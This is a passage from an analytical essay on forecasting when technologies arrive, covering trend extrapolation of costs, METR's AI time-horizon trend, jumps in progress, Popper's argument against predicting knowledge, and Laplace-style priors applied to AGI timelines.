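Another complaint is that Ord's milestone is imprecise. He describes transformative AI through several examples, including AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. These could happen many years apart, so some of the width of his interval may come from this definition rather than from ignorance about AI. But the date of a sharper milestone, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, may depend on the last few jobs, which people might keep for humans on legal or personal grounds. A forecaster could get that date right and still not know how soon a government needs to be ready.

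## When does a steady trend allow a date to be forecast?

Forecasters have done better on computers than on most other technologies, probably because computing gave them steady trends to extend. Many technologies have no such trend. After inflation, the price of coal has risen and fallen by a factor of about three over the past 150 years, with no long-term direction. Nuclear electricity in the United States has generally become more expensive. But the price per watt of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2015) imagine a sceptic asking how anyone knows that solar prices will not rise, and coal prices fall, over the next twenty years. They answer by measuring how large the errors in such extrapolations have been in the past.

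### Two rules for extending a trend

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and chip makers came to plan around his prediction. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for a more general rule, that the cost of a technology changes by about the same percentage every year. The rule can be written as *p*(*t*) = *p*(0)e^(*μt*), where *p*(*t*) is the cost after *t* years and *μ*, the drift, is negative if the cost is falling. The drift differs between technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistors became about 40% cheaper each year, solar panels about 10% and aluminium about 2%.

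Wright's law is named after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes in 1936. It holds that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. If every solar panel factory closed for ten years, the price of panels would keep falling under Moore's law but stay the same under Wright's.

### How wrong do extrapolations go?

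The obvious way to apply Moore's law is to draw the best straight line through the logarithms of past costs and extend it. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that shocks last. Writing *y* for the natural logarithm of cost, their model is

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*),

where *n*(*t*) is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. If a shortage of materials pushes up the price of solar panels this year, the forecaster starts from the higher price and applies the usual drift, without expecting the price to return to the old line.

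To forecast *τ* years ahead, she estimates the drift as the average of the last *m* yearly changes and multiplies it by *τ*. Her expected squared error is then

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The *τ* term comes from future shocks, which accumulate over the years. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from her error in estimating the drift, which she repeats in every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when she forecasts as many years ahead as her record covers. Beyond that, the error in the drift adds more uncertainty than future shocks do. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the bracket is 100 if she has five yearly changes and about 32 if she has 33, so the typical error is nearly twice as large with the shorter record.

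Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals. They used hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available in a past year and comparing the forecast with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on five yearly changes and extending up to 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula implies, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the simple model predicted. Farmer and Lafond traced the difference to autocorrelation, the tendency of one unusually good year to follow another. When they added a single number to represent it, the same for all 53 technologies, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. They chose that number to fit the errors, but a single number could easily have fitted some horizons and failed at others.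 Longer records gave better forecasts, which suggests that the drift of a typical technology is fairly stable. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few records are long enough to test this.

These results are encouraging because they mean that a forecaster can know roughly how wrong she is likely to be. However, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity. Someone forecasting the cost of nuclear power in its early years could not have known that it belonged in the discarded group. The test therefore measures how well people can extend a trend in a technology that kept improving, and the errors for a young technology may be larger.

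For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a noise *K* of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. The price in 2013 was $0.82 a watt, so the median forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents. The 95% interval runs from about 2 cents to $1.13, and there is about a 5% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The forecast is still useful despite its wide range, because it implies that a large fall in price is very likely.

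### Does it help to count production?

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's on 51 of the same technologies, although it uses data on production as well as cost. Their model of Wright's law sets the change in log cost equal to a constant, *ω*, times the change in the log of cumulative production, plus noise. They gave the Wright forecasts a large advantage by using the production that actually followed, which no real forecaster would know.

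This happened because production usually grows at a fairly steady percentage rate, and cumulative production grows more steadily still, since the sum evens out good and bad years. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate *r*, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with a drift of *ωr*. For solar panels, *ω* is −0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by 23%. Multiplying *ω* by solar's growth rate of 0.318 gives a drift of −0.121, the same as Lafond and colleagues found from prices alone.

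To get a date from Wright's law, a forecaster also has to predict production. A tenfold fall in the price of solar panels requires cumulative production to grow about 430-fold, which takes 19 years at the past rate of growth and 38 years at half that rate. Production is probably harder to extrapolate than cost, as Farmer and Lafond suspected. In a rough exercise, they extended the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar panels would supply 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its energy. The extrapolation will miss its date by a wide margin, and the agency's scenario will probably prove much too slow.

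Wright's law is more useful than Moore's law to someone who can influence production. If making more panels makes them cheaper, a government that buys panels brings forward the date of cheap solar power, and a forecaster can estimate by how much. Moore's law can't account for those purchases because it predicts cost from time alone. But Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that higher production causes costs to fall. Cheaper panels also sell better, so falling costs may cause some of the growth in production.

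### From a trend to a date

Planners often want to turn the forecast around. They have a price in mind and want to know when the technology will reach it. Suppose log cost falls by *v* a year on average, with noise *K*, and has a distance *d* still to go. For a random walk with drift, the time until it first gets there has an average of

*d*/*v*

and a variance of

*dK*²/*v*³.

A tenfold fall in cost is a distance of ln 10, or 2.3, on a log scale. If cost falls at 10% a year with noise of 15%, the average wait is 23 years, with a standard deviation of about 7 years. The 80% interval runs from about 15 to 33 years, so its late end is a little over twice as far away as its early end, compared with 22 times as far under a constant hazard rate. A steady trend narrows the interval because cost falls gradually, which makes the event very unlikely next year and likely once most of the fall has happened.

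The variance of the date is inversely proportional to the cube of the trend's speed, so slow trends give very uncertain dates unless they are also very smooth. The table applies the formulas to the drift and noise that Lafond and colleagues estimated for four technologies.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Noise | Average wait for a tenfold fall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
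| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.240 | 5 years | 1 year |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.153 | 19 years | 6 years |
| Geothermal electricity | 0.049 | 0.022 | 47 years | 3 years |
| Primary aluminium | 0.022 | 0.080 | 105 years | 37 years |

Transistors improved the least evenly of the four from year to year, but their date is the least uncertain because they improved so quickly that a bad year delayed them by only a few months. Geothermal electricity improved slowly but very evenly, so its date looks more certain than solar's, even though that date is more than twice as far away.

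These standard deviations are too small because they assume that the forecaster knows the drift. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of 10% for solar, which gives the average wait of 23 years in the example above the table. Lafond and colleagues estimated 12% from a longer run of prices, which gives the 19 years in the table. With 33 yearly changes and noise of 0.15, the standard error of the drift is about 2.6 percentage points. If the true rate is one standard error below 10%, the tenfold fall takes 31 years, and if it is one standard error above, it takes 18. With only five yearly changes, the same calculation gives a range of 14 to 70 years.

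Accounting for everything, including autocorrelation, widens the interval a great deal. With Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar, the chance that the price is below a tenth of its starting level reaches 10% after about 12 years and 90% only after about 55 years. The late end of the interval moves much further than the early end because a drift close to zero can delay that price drop almost indefinitely.

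The same method can forecast when one technology will become cheaper than another. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival to solar panels that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not getting any cheaper. The logarithm of solar's price has to fall by ln 3, or about 1.1, so solar has an even chance of being cheaper after 11 years, in 2024. More noise in the rival's price would make that date less certain but would not change it. The comparison covers only panels. The price of solar electricity also depends on installation, land, interest rates and storage, and Farmer and Lafond did not have consistent records for these costs.

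### The length of tasks that AI can do

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to each system's results to find the task length at which the system should succeed half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and the AI usually finishes much faster.

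*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the measurement with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Suppose the milestone is a time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so reaching 167 takes 3.8 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, that would take about 11 months, and AI would reach the milestone in January 2027. If it doubles every 131 days, that would take about 16 months, until the middle of 2027. If it doubles every 196 days, that would take a little over 24 months,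 until early 2028.

All of this spread comes from the choice of starting year. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, longer records gave better forecasts, which would favour the slowest rate. But that holds only if the drift is constant, and in AI it may not be. In a November 2026 report on progress inside Anthropic, summarised by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to AI research. The estimate uses an index of many benchmarks rather than time horizons, and it depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger concedes that one could still argue from public models alone that the pace had not changed apart from a single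 step up.

If AI is speeding up AI research, a random walk with constant drift is the wrong model, and even the 89-day rate may give a date that is too late. But analysts have inferred the doubling of speed from only about a year of data, and Farmer and Lafond's formula implies larger forecast errors when a trend is estimated from a short record.

METR's old tasks could not have shown which of the three rates is right. In May 2026 METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because it had too few tasks that long. Nine months after Claude Opus 4.6, the three doubling times imply horizons of about 100, 50 and 30 hours, all above that limit. In November 2026 Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes more open-ended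 work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but AI is weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, re-analysed METR's older data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large equals 1.2 doublings and would move the forecast date for a 167-hour horizon by three and a half months at the fastest rate and about eight months at the slowest. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its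 most skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether a doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. In his analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best systems passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so a trend fitted to those years may be too steep. But this cannot explain all of the recent speed, because the best time horizon rose from about one hour to about twelve between February 2025 and February 2026, doubling roughly every 100 days, and all of that growth was above the easier range.

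A time horizon of 167 hours would also mean less than it seems to. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people it times know as little about the project as a new employee would, and someone who already knows the project might finish the same work much sooner. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work. A 50% success rate is also a low standard of reliability. In May 2026, METR's leading result was a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% reliability and 3.1 hours at 80%. At the doubling times above, a gap of that size equals 7 to 15 months of growth.

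Ramez Naam argues that the trend no longer matches AI's progress on real work. His essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that AI could complete there with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario would imply. The data cover only four months at one company, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. But his explanation is plausible. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and developers can train AI most easily on such tasks, so AI may improve faster on them than on other work.

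### Progress in jumps

Farmer and Lafond found little sign of shocks larger than a normal distribution allows. But other measures of technology move in steps. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, Kenzi M'Hamdi and Dawoon Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two electronic component distributors to track 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each capability, they measured the level that only the best 1% of products reach. They counted a rise of at least 26% from one observation to the next as a substantial advance. Of the 63 episodes of advance they found, 49 lasted a single year. Over the three years beginning with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the total improvement on average.

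Both findings can be true. Farmer and Lafond mostly followed average costs, which blend many products together, while M'Hamdi and Jeong followed the best products on sale. Progress made in many small steps also looks much like a steady trend over several decades. But when a milestone is close, such as a further 20% improvement in a capability, the average growth rate is little help in forecasting the date, because the date depends on when the next step comes.

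M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to predict the steps in a larger set of 204 capabilities. They compared a model that used only the past movements of the best products with one that added twenty facts about the market, such as how many products were on sale and how strongly manufacturers competed. The extra information made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. When the fuller model gave a 30–40% chance of an advance, one followed only 10% of the time. They had no data on prices, sales or what customers needed, any of which might have helped.

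The time since the last advance also did not reliably help predict the next one, after adjustment for slow changes in how often advances occur. The next advance therefore looks rather like an event with a constant hazard. Advances occurred in about 11% of the yearly observations. If every capability had that chance of advancing each year, the average wait would be about nine years and the 80% interval would run from 1 to 20 years.

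Jumps can also be far larger than those in electronics. AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Its clearest examples concern the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic. The steamship *Oregon* managed 18.6 knots in 1884. In 1919 a bomber made the first non-stop flight across, at 106 knots, which AI Impacts (2015) counts as 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Someone extending the trend in ships would have expected that speed in about 2270. The intercontinental missile of 1957 brought a further jump of about 500 years.

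In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, 20 of 38 trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had one equal to at least a hundred. These shares are too high to serve as a base rate, because AI Impacts looked for cases where it suspected a jump. Some of the jumps also depend on how one draws the earlier trend. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) counted only ten events that were both clear and equal to more than a century of progress. A separate tally in the LessWrong forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

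An earlier page, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low" and found the usual arguments for a jump near AGI unconvincing. One argument is that developers could copy the first human-level system onto many computers at once. AI Impacts replied that the same is true of all software, and that a new program normally replaces one that was only slightly worse. AI Impacts wrote this before finishing its historical investigation. The low base rate may still be right, though, if it means the chance of a jump in any one year, since some of the trends run for centuries.

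Even a small yearly chance of a sudden jump matters over a long forecast. Suppose a trend puts a milestone 23 years away, and there is a 1% chance each year that a new kind of machine jumps straight past it. The chance of such a jump before the trend reaches the milestone is then about 21%. A jump in one measure may still be foreseeable from another. Nothing in the record of ships pointed to the 1919 flight, but the range and speed of aeroplanes had been rising for years. A forecaster is therefore safer following the rival technologies that might reach a milestone than relying on the record of the current leader.

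### Which level is the milestone?

For solar panels, the important level is fairly clear, because buyers will switch when solar is cheaper than the alternative. Nobody knows the corresponding level for AI. A time horizon of a month might be enough to automate most research, or it might take a horizon of years. The table shows how many months after February 2026 AI would reach three possible levels, starting from a horizon of 12 hours and counting 2,000 hours as a year of work.

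| Time horizon needed | 89-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 196-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 11 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| One year of work | 22 months | 32 months | 48 months |
| Ten years of work | 31 months | 46 months | 69 months |

The dates run from early 2027 to late 2031, but all of them assume a steady trend that continues well past the range METR could measure in May 2026. A mistake about the required level shifts the date less when the trend is fast. If the required level is ten times higher than the forecaster thinks, the forecast date is about ten months too early at the 89-day rate. For solar panels, at 10% a year, a tenfold mistake shifts the date by 23 years.

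This tolerance helps only if the trend measures the ability that matters, and METR's November update describes an ability that the trend may miss. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, which is part of its own research, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Forecasters cannot extrapolate a rate of improvement for a task at which AI has never succeeded.

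## Can an invention be dated before anyone knows how it will work?

Before anyone has built a working version of a technology, or had the idea that makes it work, forecasters have no costs or test scores to extrapolate. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that predicting the growth of knowledge in this situation is logically impossible, whatever the method.

He published the argument in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By "historicism" he meant the belief that history follows laws from which scientists can foretell its course. His main target was Marxism, which he had briefly accepted as a teenager, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his five steps:

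1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Therefore historicism, which aims at such a theory, collapses.

Few people would dispute the first step, so the argument depends mostly on the second. Popper's reason for the second step was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had a full and correct account of how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. Popper found this reasoning convincing but did not consider it a proof. He worked out a formal proof separately, in a book published in 1982.

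### What Popper's argument rules out

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody knows it now. A teacher could use the same reasoning to tell his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because they can't know answers they don't know. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions whose answers they don't know.

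This refutes Popper's claim to have settled the matter by logic alone. It weakens his conclusion less, since past discoveries have surprised people so often that more surprises are very likely, as Mises Wire accepts. But that expectation is itself a prediction about the growth of knowledge, which suggests that some such predictions are reasonable.

For dates, a more useful objection is that people can predict that a problem will be solved without knowing the solution. In the early twentieth century, some people foresaw television without knowing how to build a set. Sometimes people can even predict when the knowledge will arrive. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, most of the human DNA sequence was unknown, but the planners expected to read it within 15 years. They knew what the work consisted of and could estimate how fast it would go. The project's leaders declared the sequence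 complete in 2003.

Popper's formal proof leaves room for predicting when an invention will arrive without knowing how it will work. He tries to show that no predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. Suppose someone asks a computer on Monday what it will print on Friday. Friday's output depends on everything the computer does in the meantime, including its work on this question, so it cannot reach the answer before going through those steps. Popper applied the same reasoning to whole societies, which have no faster outside observer to do the calculation. But a computer can often estimate from its speed and the number of steps left that it will finish a job by Friday, without knowing the answer.

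Popper limited his conclusion to events that new knowledge influences, and he accepted that economists could predict what will happen under stated conditions. A conditional forecast, such as how far the price of solar panels will fall if production doubles, is compatible with his argument. But it still matters when a crucial idea is missing, because nobody can then list the remaining work and add up how long it will take.

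### Are even probabilities impossible?

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Popper. He calls a claim a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it states what nobody can know yet. According to a passage quoted on the website noah's notes, he thinks no good explanation can give even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. If he is right, a wide 80% interval for an undiscovered technology is as much a prophecy as a single date. In *Against Bayesianism*, his interview with Walker, Deutsch also rejects the broader view that rational people should express their beliefs as probabilities.

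The website adds that people in 1900 had not even conceived of nuclear power or the internet. This is a good objection to forecasting the most important invention of the 2050s, since nobody can put a probability on an event they cannot describe. It has less force once people can describe the milestone. In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, a scientist learns to release the energy of atoms in 1933, and atomic engines enter industry in 1953. The first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in 1954. Wells was lucky with the dates, since he had no method that could have produced them. But he had described an event to which a forecaster could attach probabilities, 24 years before anyone discovered fission.

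The history of solar panels is also a problem for Deutsch's argument. Engineers cut the price by a factor of more than 2,000 using inventions that nobody could have described in 1956, yet Farmer and Lafond could estimate roughly how wrong forecasts for such technologies tend to be. Deutsch could reply that they were extrapolating without an explanation, and that a trend nobody can explain may stop without warning. That is a reason to treat their probabilities as tentative, but it doesn't make them meaningless.

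### Known principles and missing ones

In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the moon before the end of the decade, and it did so in July 1969. The physics of the journey was almost three hundred years old, and rockets had already put people into space. Engineers could list most of what they still had to build, and the government was willing to pay for it.

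X-rays were at the other extreme. Wilhelm Röntgen came across them in 1895 while studying electrical discharges in glass tubes, and within months doctors were using them to look at broken bones. A surgeon in 1890 who wanted to see inside a living patient had no basis for predicting when that would be possible. Waiting for the principle to be discovered and then forecasting the engineering would not have helped much either, because the engineering took so little time.

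Many cases lie in between. Soon after Rutherford's "moonshine" speech in 1933, Szilard realised that an element that released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one could sustain a chain reaction. He did not know which element would do this, and he spent time on the wrong ones. So for the five years before fission was discovered, he knew what to look for, but not when anyone would find it or even whether it existed.

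Fusion shows that knowing the principle behind an invention may not be enough to date it. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how fusion powers the sun, and the United States tested a fusion bomb in 1952, three years before Bhabha predicted that fusion would be controlled within two decades. But nobody understood well how very hot gas behaves inside a machine built to hold it in place, and much of the work since then has gone into finding out.

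AI researchers disagree about whether AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. In the October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, about half thought it did. If they are right, measurements of present systems may give little idea of when AGI will arrive.

### Counting the failures so far

A forecaster who knows nothing about how an invention will work still knows how long people have been trying to make it. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning this kind of track record into a probability. He used it to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

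For an invention, treat each year of effort as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and start by regarding every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p*. In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row averages 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance that the next *m* trials fail, given that *n* have failed already, is the ratio of these averages:

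(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

Suppose engineers have tried to build a device for nine years without success. The chance that they succeed next year is 1 in 11. The chance that they fail for another ten years is 1 in 2, so the median wait is another ten years. If they are still failing after 19 years, the median wait will be another 20 years, because each failure lowers the forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance of success.

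Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. The field of AI is usually dated to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, which gives 64 years of failure by 2020. The chance of success in the next 16 years, by 2036, is then 1 − 65/81, or about 20%. Other starting points and units of effort give very different answers.

| Start of the effort | One trial | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
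|---|---|---|
| 1800 | A year | 7% |
| 1956 | A year | 20% |
| 2000 | A year | 43% |
| 1956 | One researcher's work for a year | 71% |

After a long run of failures, Laplace's rule gives a probability of success by a given date that is close to the share of all effort up to that date that is still to come. If effort is measured in years, the share in 2020 was a fifth, because 16 of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036 remained. If it is measured by the work of each researcher, the share was more than half, because the field was growing quickly.

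The rule's worst fault is its starting point. It treats all values of *p* as equally likely, so it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. A forecaster who used it in 1956, counting each year as a trial, would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Counting in months would have raised the figure to 99%, and counting in two-year periods would have lowered it to 83%, though the choice of unit has nothing to do with AI.

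Davidson therefore chooses the chance of success on the first trial from general knowledge about ambitious research, and calls the result a "semi-informative prior". If that chance is 1/*N*, and the forecaster otherwise reasons as Laplace did, the chance of success after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson's central figure for *N* is 300, so someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI even odds of arriving by 2255. The 64 years of failure then lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, which makes the chance of AGI by 2036 about 4%.

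The start date now matters much less. With *N* at 100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9% to 12%, compared with 20% to 43% under Laplace's rule. But the answer depends heavily on *N*, and the evidence for any particular value is weak. Davidson lists 11 major scientific and technological goals that took a median of 75 years to achieve. Including goals that were never achieved would suggest a longer wait. He also reasons that technologies with an effect on work comparable to AGI's have appeared less than once a century, so the yearly chance should be below 1%. He calls his arguments fairly weak and thinks others could reasonably choose a figure three times higher or lower.

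He then repeats the exercise with growth in research effort and in computing power as the trials, which gives 8% and 15% respectively by 2036. He combines these with the figure for calendar years, allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrives at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give from 1% to 18% for 2036.

One reader of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong that explains the report, called the method "useless". The reader thought it made no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" of AGI, or to let its probability determine those of all later trials. Davidson's defence is that one can use the same formulas without believing in trials, by reading them as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave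 much lower chances of AGI at first, but after a few decades they came within a factor of two of the simpler model, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain must allow that there may be only one. These points answer the objection to trials fairly well, but they don't further support the figure of 300.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, used the result to decide how much proof a forecast of early AI needs. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060, and described Davidson's figures as lower but not much lower. That is fair for 2036, but Davidson's method gives only about 13% for 2060. To raise that to 50%, the evidence about AI itself has to be nearly seven times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2060 as if it doesn't.

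Davidson deliberately left that evidence out. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because AI was then so far from AGI. Five years later, AI can complete software tasks that take people half a day, so the omission may well make the figures too low.

### Right idea, missing part

Laplace's rule gives an attempt in the first year the same weight as one in the fiftieth. But an attempt made before some necessary component exists has almost no chance, so its failure is weak evidence about what will happen once the component is available. In *Timing Technology*, the essayist Gwern Branwen collects ideas that were correct but came too early. People foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, and companies later spent large sums on headsets that disappointed. Jaron Lanier, who built some of them, blames the cost of sensors, displays and batteries. Charles Babbage designed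 a programmable computer in the 1830s, but he had only slow mechanical parts to build it from.

When a product fails because its technology is immature, people can easily mistake the cause for a lack of demand. Visitors to the 1964 World's Fair in New York could try a videophone, but it did not catch on because the early machines were not good enough. People said instead that nobody wanted to put on make-up before a call. By 2012, Branwen's aunt was making video calls on her iPhone.

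So a forecaster should probably start counting failures when the last missing prerequisite arrives, though people often can't tell which one was last until somebody succeeds. Davidson applies this idea by trying 2000 as an alternative start date, because computing power on the scale of a human brain became affordable around then. When he also assumes a fairly high chance of success on the first trial and measures effort by computing power, he gets a 28% chance of AGI by 2036.

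An invention can sometimes be dated before anyone knows how it will work, if something it requires is improving at a steady rate. In 1970 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll in which most of his colleagues expected human-level AI in 10 to 100 years and broadly agreed that hardware was not the main obstacle. Branwen thinks the success of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, proves them wrong, and that their computers fell short by a factor of at least a million. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, so at one doubling every two years, computers would have been ready around 2009. Deep learning took off in 2012. Nobody in 1970 could have made this calculation with confidence, because Branwen's factor of a million comes from hindsight. But it suggests that the researchers were misled more by their mistake about what was missing than by their ignorance of how AI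 would eventually work.

The arrival of an invention's prerequisites sets only the earliest date it could be built. Palmer Luckey, founder of the headset company Oculus, says someone could have built his Rift headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, or in 2008 for about $500, but nobody was paying attention. An invention can also work because of a fact its inventor doesn't know. Guglielmo Marconi's attempt to send radio signals across the Atlantic looked hopeless, because radio waves travel in straight lines and the Earth is curved. It worked because a layer of the upper atmosphere, unknown to him, reflects the waves back down.

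Branwen concludes that a trend such as Moore's law can date an invention to within about a decade. That is useful to a government agency funding many projects at once, but of little use to a company that has to launch in the right year. Nearly all his examples are ideas that eventually worked, which makes visionaries look more reliable about outcomes than they are. The examples are better evidence about timing, because visionaries predicted the dates of even these successful ideas poorly.

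### Rival views of history

Some people are confident about AI's future without relying on any account of how it will work. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence was coming, that nobody could yet predict what process would produce it, and that the process was not important. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) use Vinge as an early example of a "transformationalist", someone who expects continued AI development to change society profoundly, and call those who doubt this "sceptics". They think the two camps disagree more about how history works than about the machines.

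They reduce the dispute to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we would recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether technological progress will speed up, hold steady or stall. On the last question, Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, rising fast and then levelling off, but that new technologies keep replacing old ones, so progress as a whole accelerates. The physicist Theodore Modis replies that progress as a whole follows an S-curve too. He once fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of people, but in the United States it has passed 90%. Other sceptics refuse to forecast that far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limits his estimates of AI's effects to ten years.

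Fisher and Severini are right that fitting a curve to the past doesn't justify extending it, and Popper would have recognised Kurzweil's law of history as historicism. But they go too far in treating these questions as beyond scientific proof, because views of history become testable when their holders give dates. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal output and predicted that the pace of technological progress would become practically infinite by 2025 at the latest. That did not happen. Economists can also measure whether progress is getting harder. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, a year of one researcher's work will achieve less in 2036 than it did in 1956, and the 71% in the table above is too high.

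They also argue that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof because they have to defend an answer to all three questions. That is true of anyone as certain as Vinge, but someone who gives AGI an 8% chance by 2036 has a much lighter burden, because she can doubt all three answers and still reach that figure. A sceptic who rules out AGI before 2100 must also defend that claim. Even Davidson's most pessimistic inputs, which include a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, give it a 5% chance of arriving by then.

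## Does chaos put the dates of inventions out of reach?

Popper's argument concerns ideas that nobody has had yet. Chaos would be a problem even for a forecaster who already knew those ideas. If small differences grow in the history of technology as they do in the weather, a missed train or a chance conversation could move an invention by decades, and nobody could predict the change.

### How far ahead can anyone see?

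Physicists call this growth of small differences sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Take two copies of a chaotic system that start a very small distance *δ*₀ apart. After a time *t*, the distance between them is on average about

*δ*(*t*) = *δ*₀e^(*λt*),

where *λ* is the Lyapunov exponent. If *λ* is positive, differences grow. If it is negative they shrink, as they do when two marbles roll to the bottom of the same bowl.

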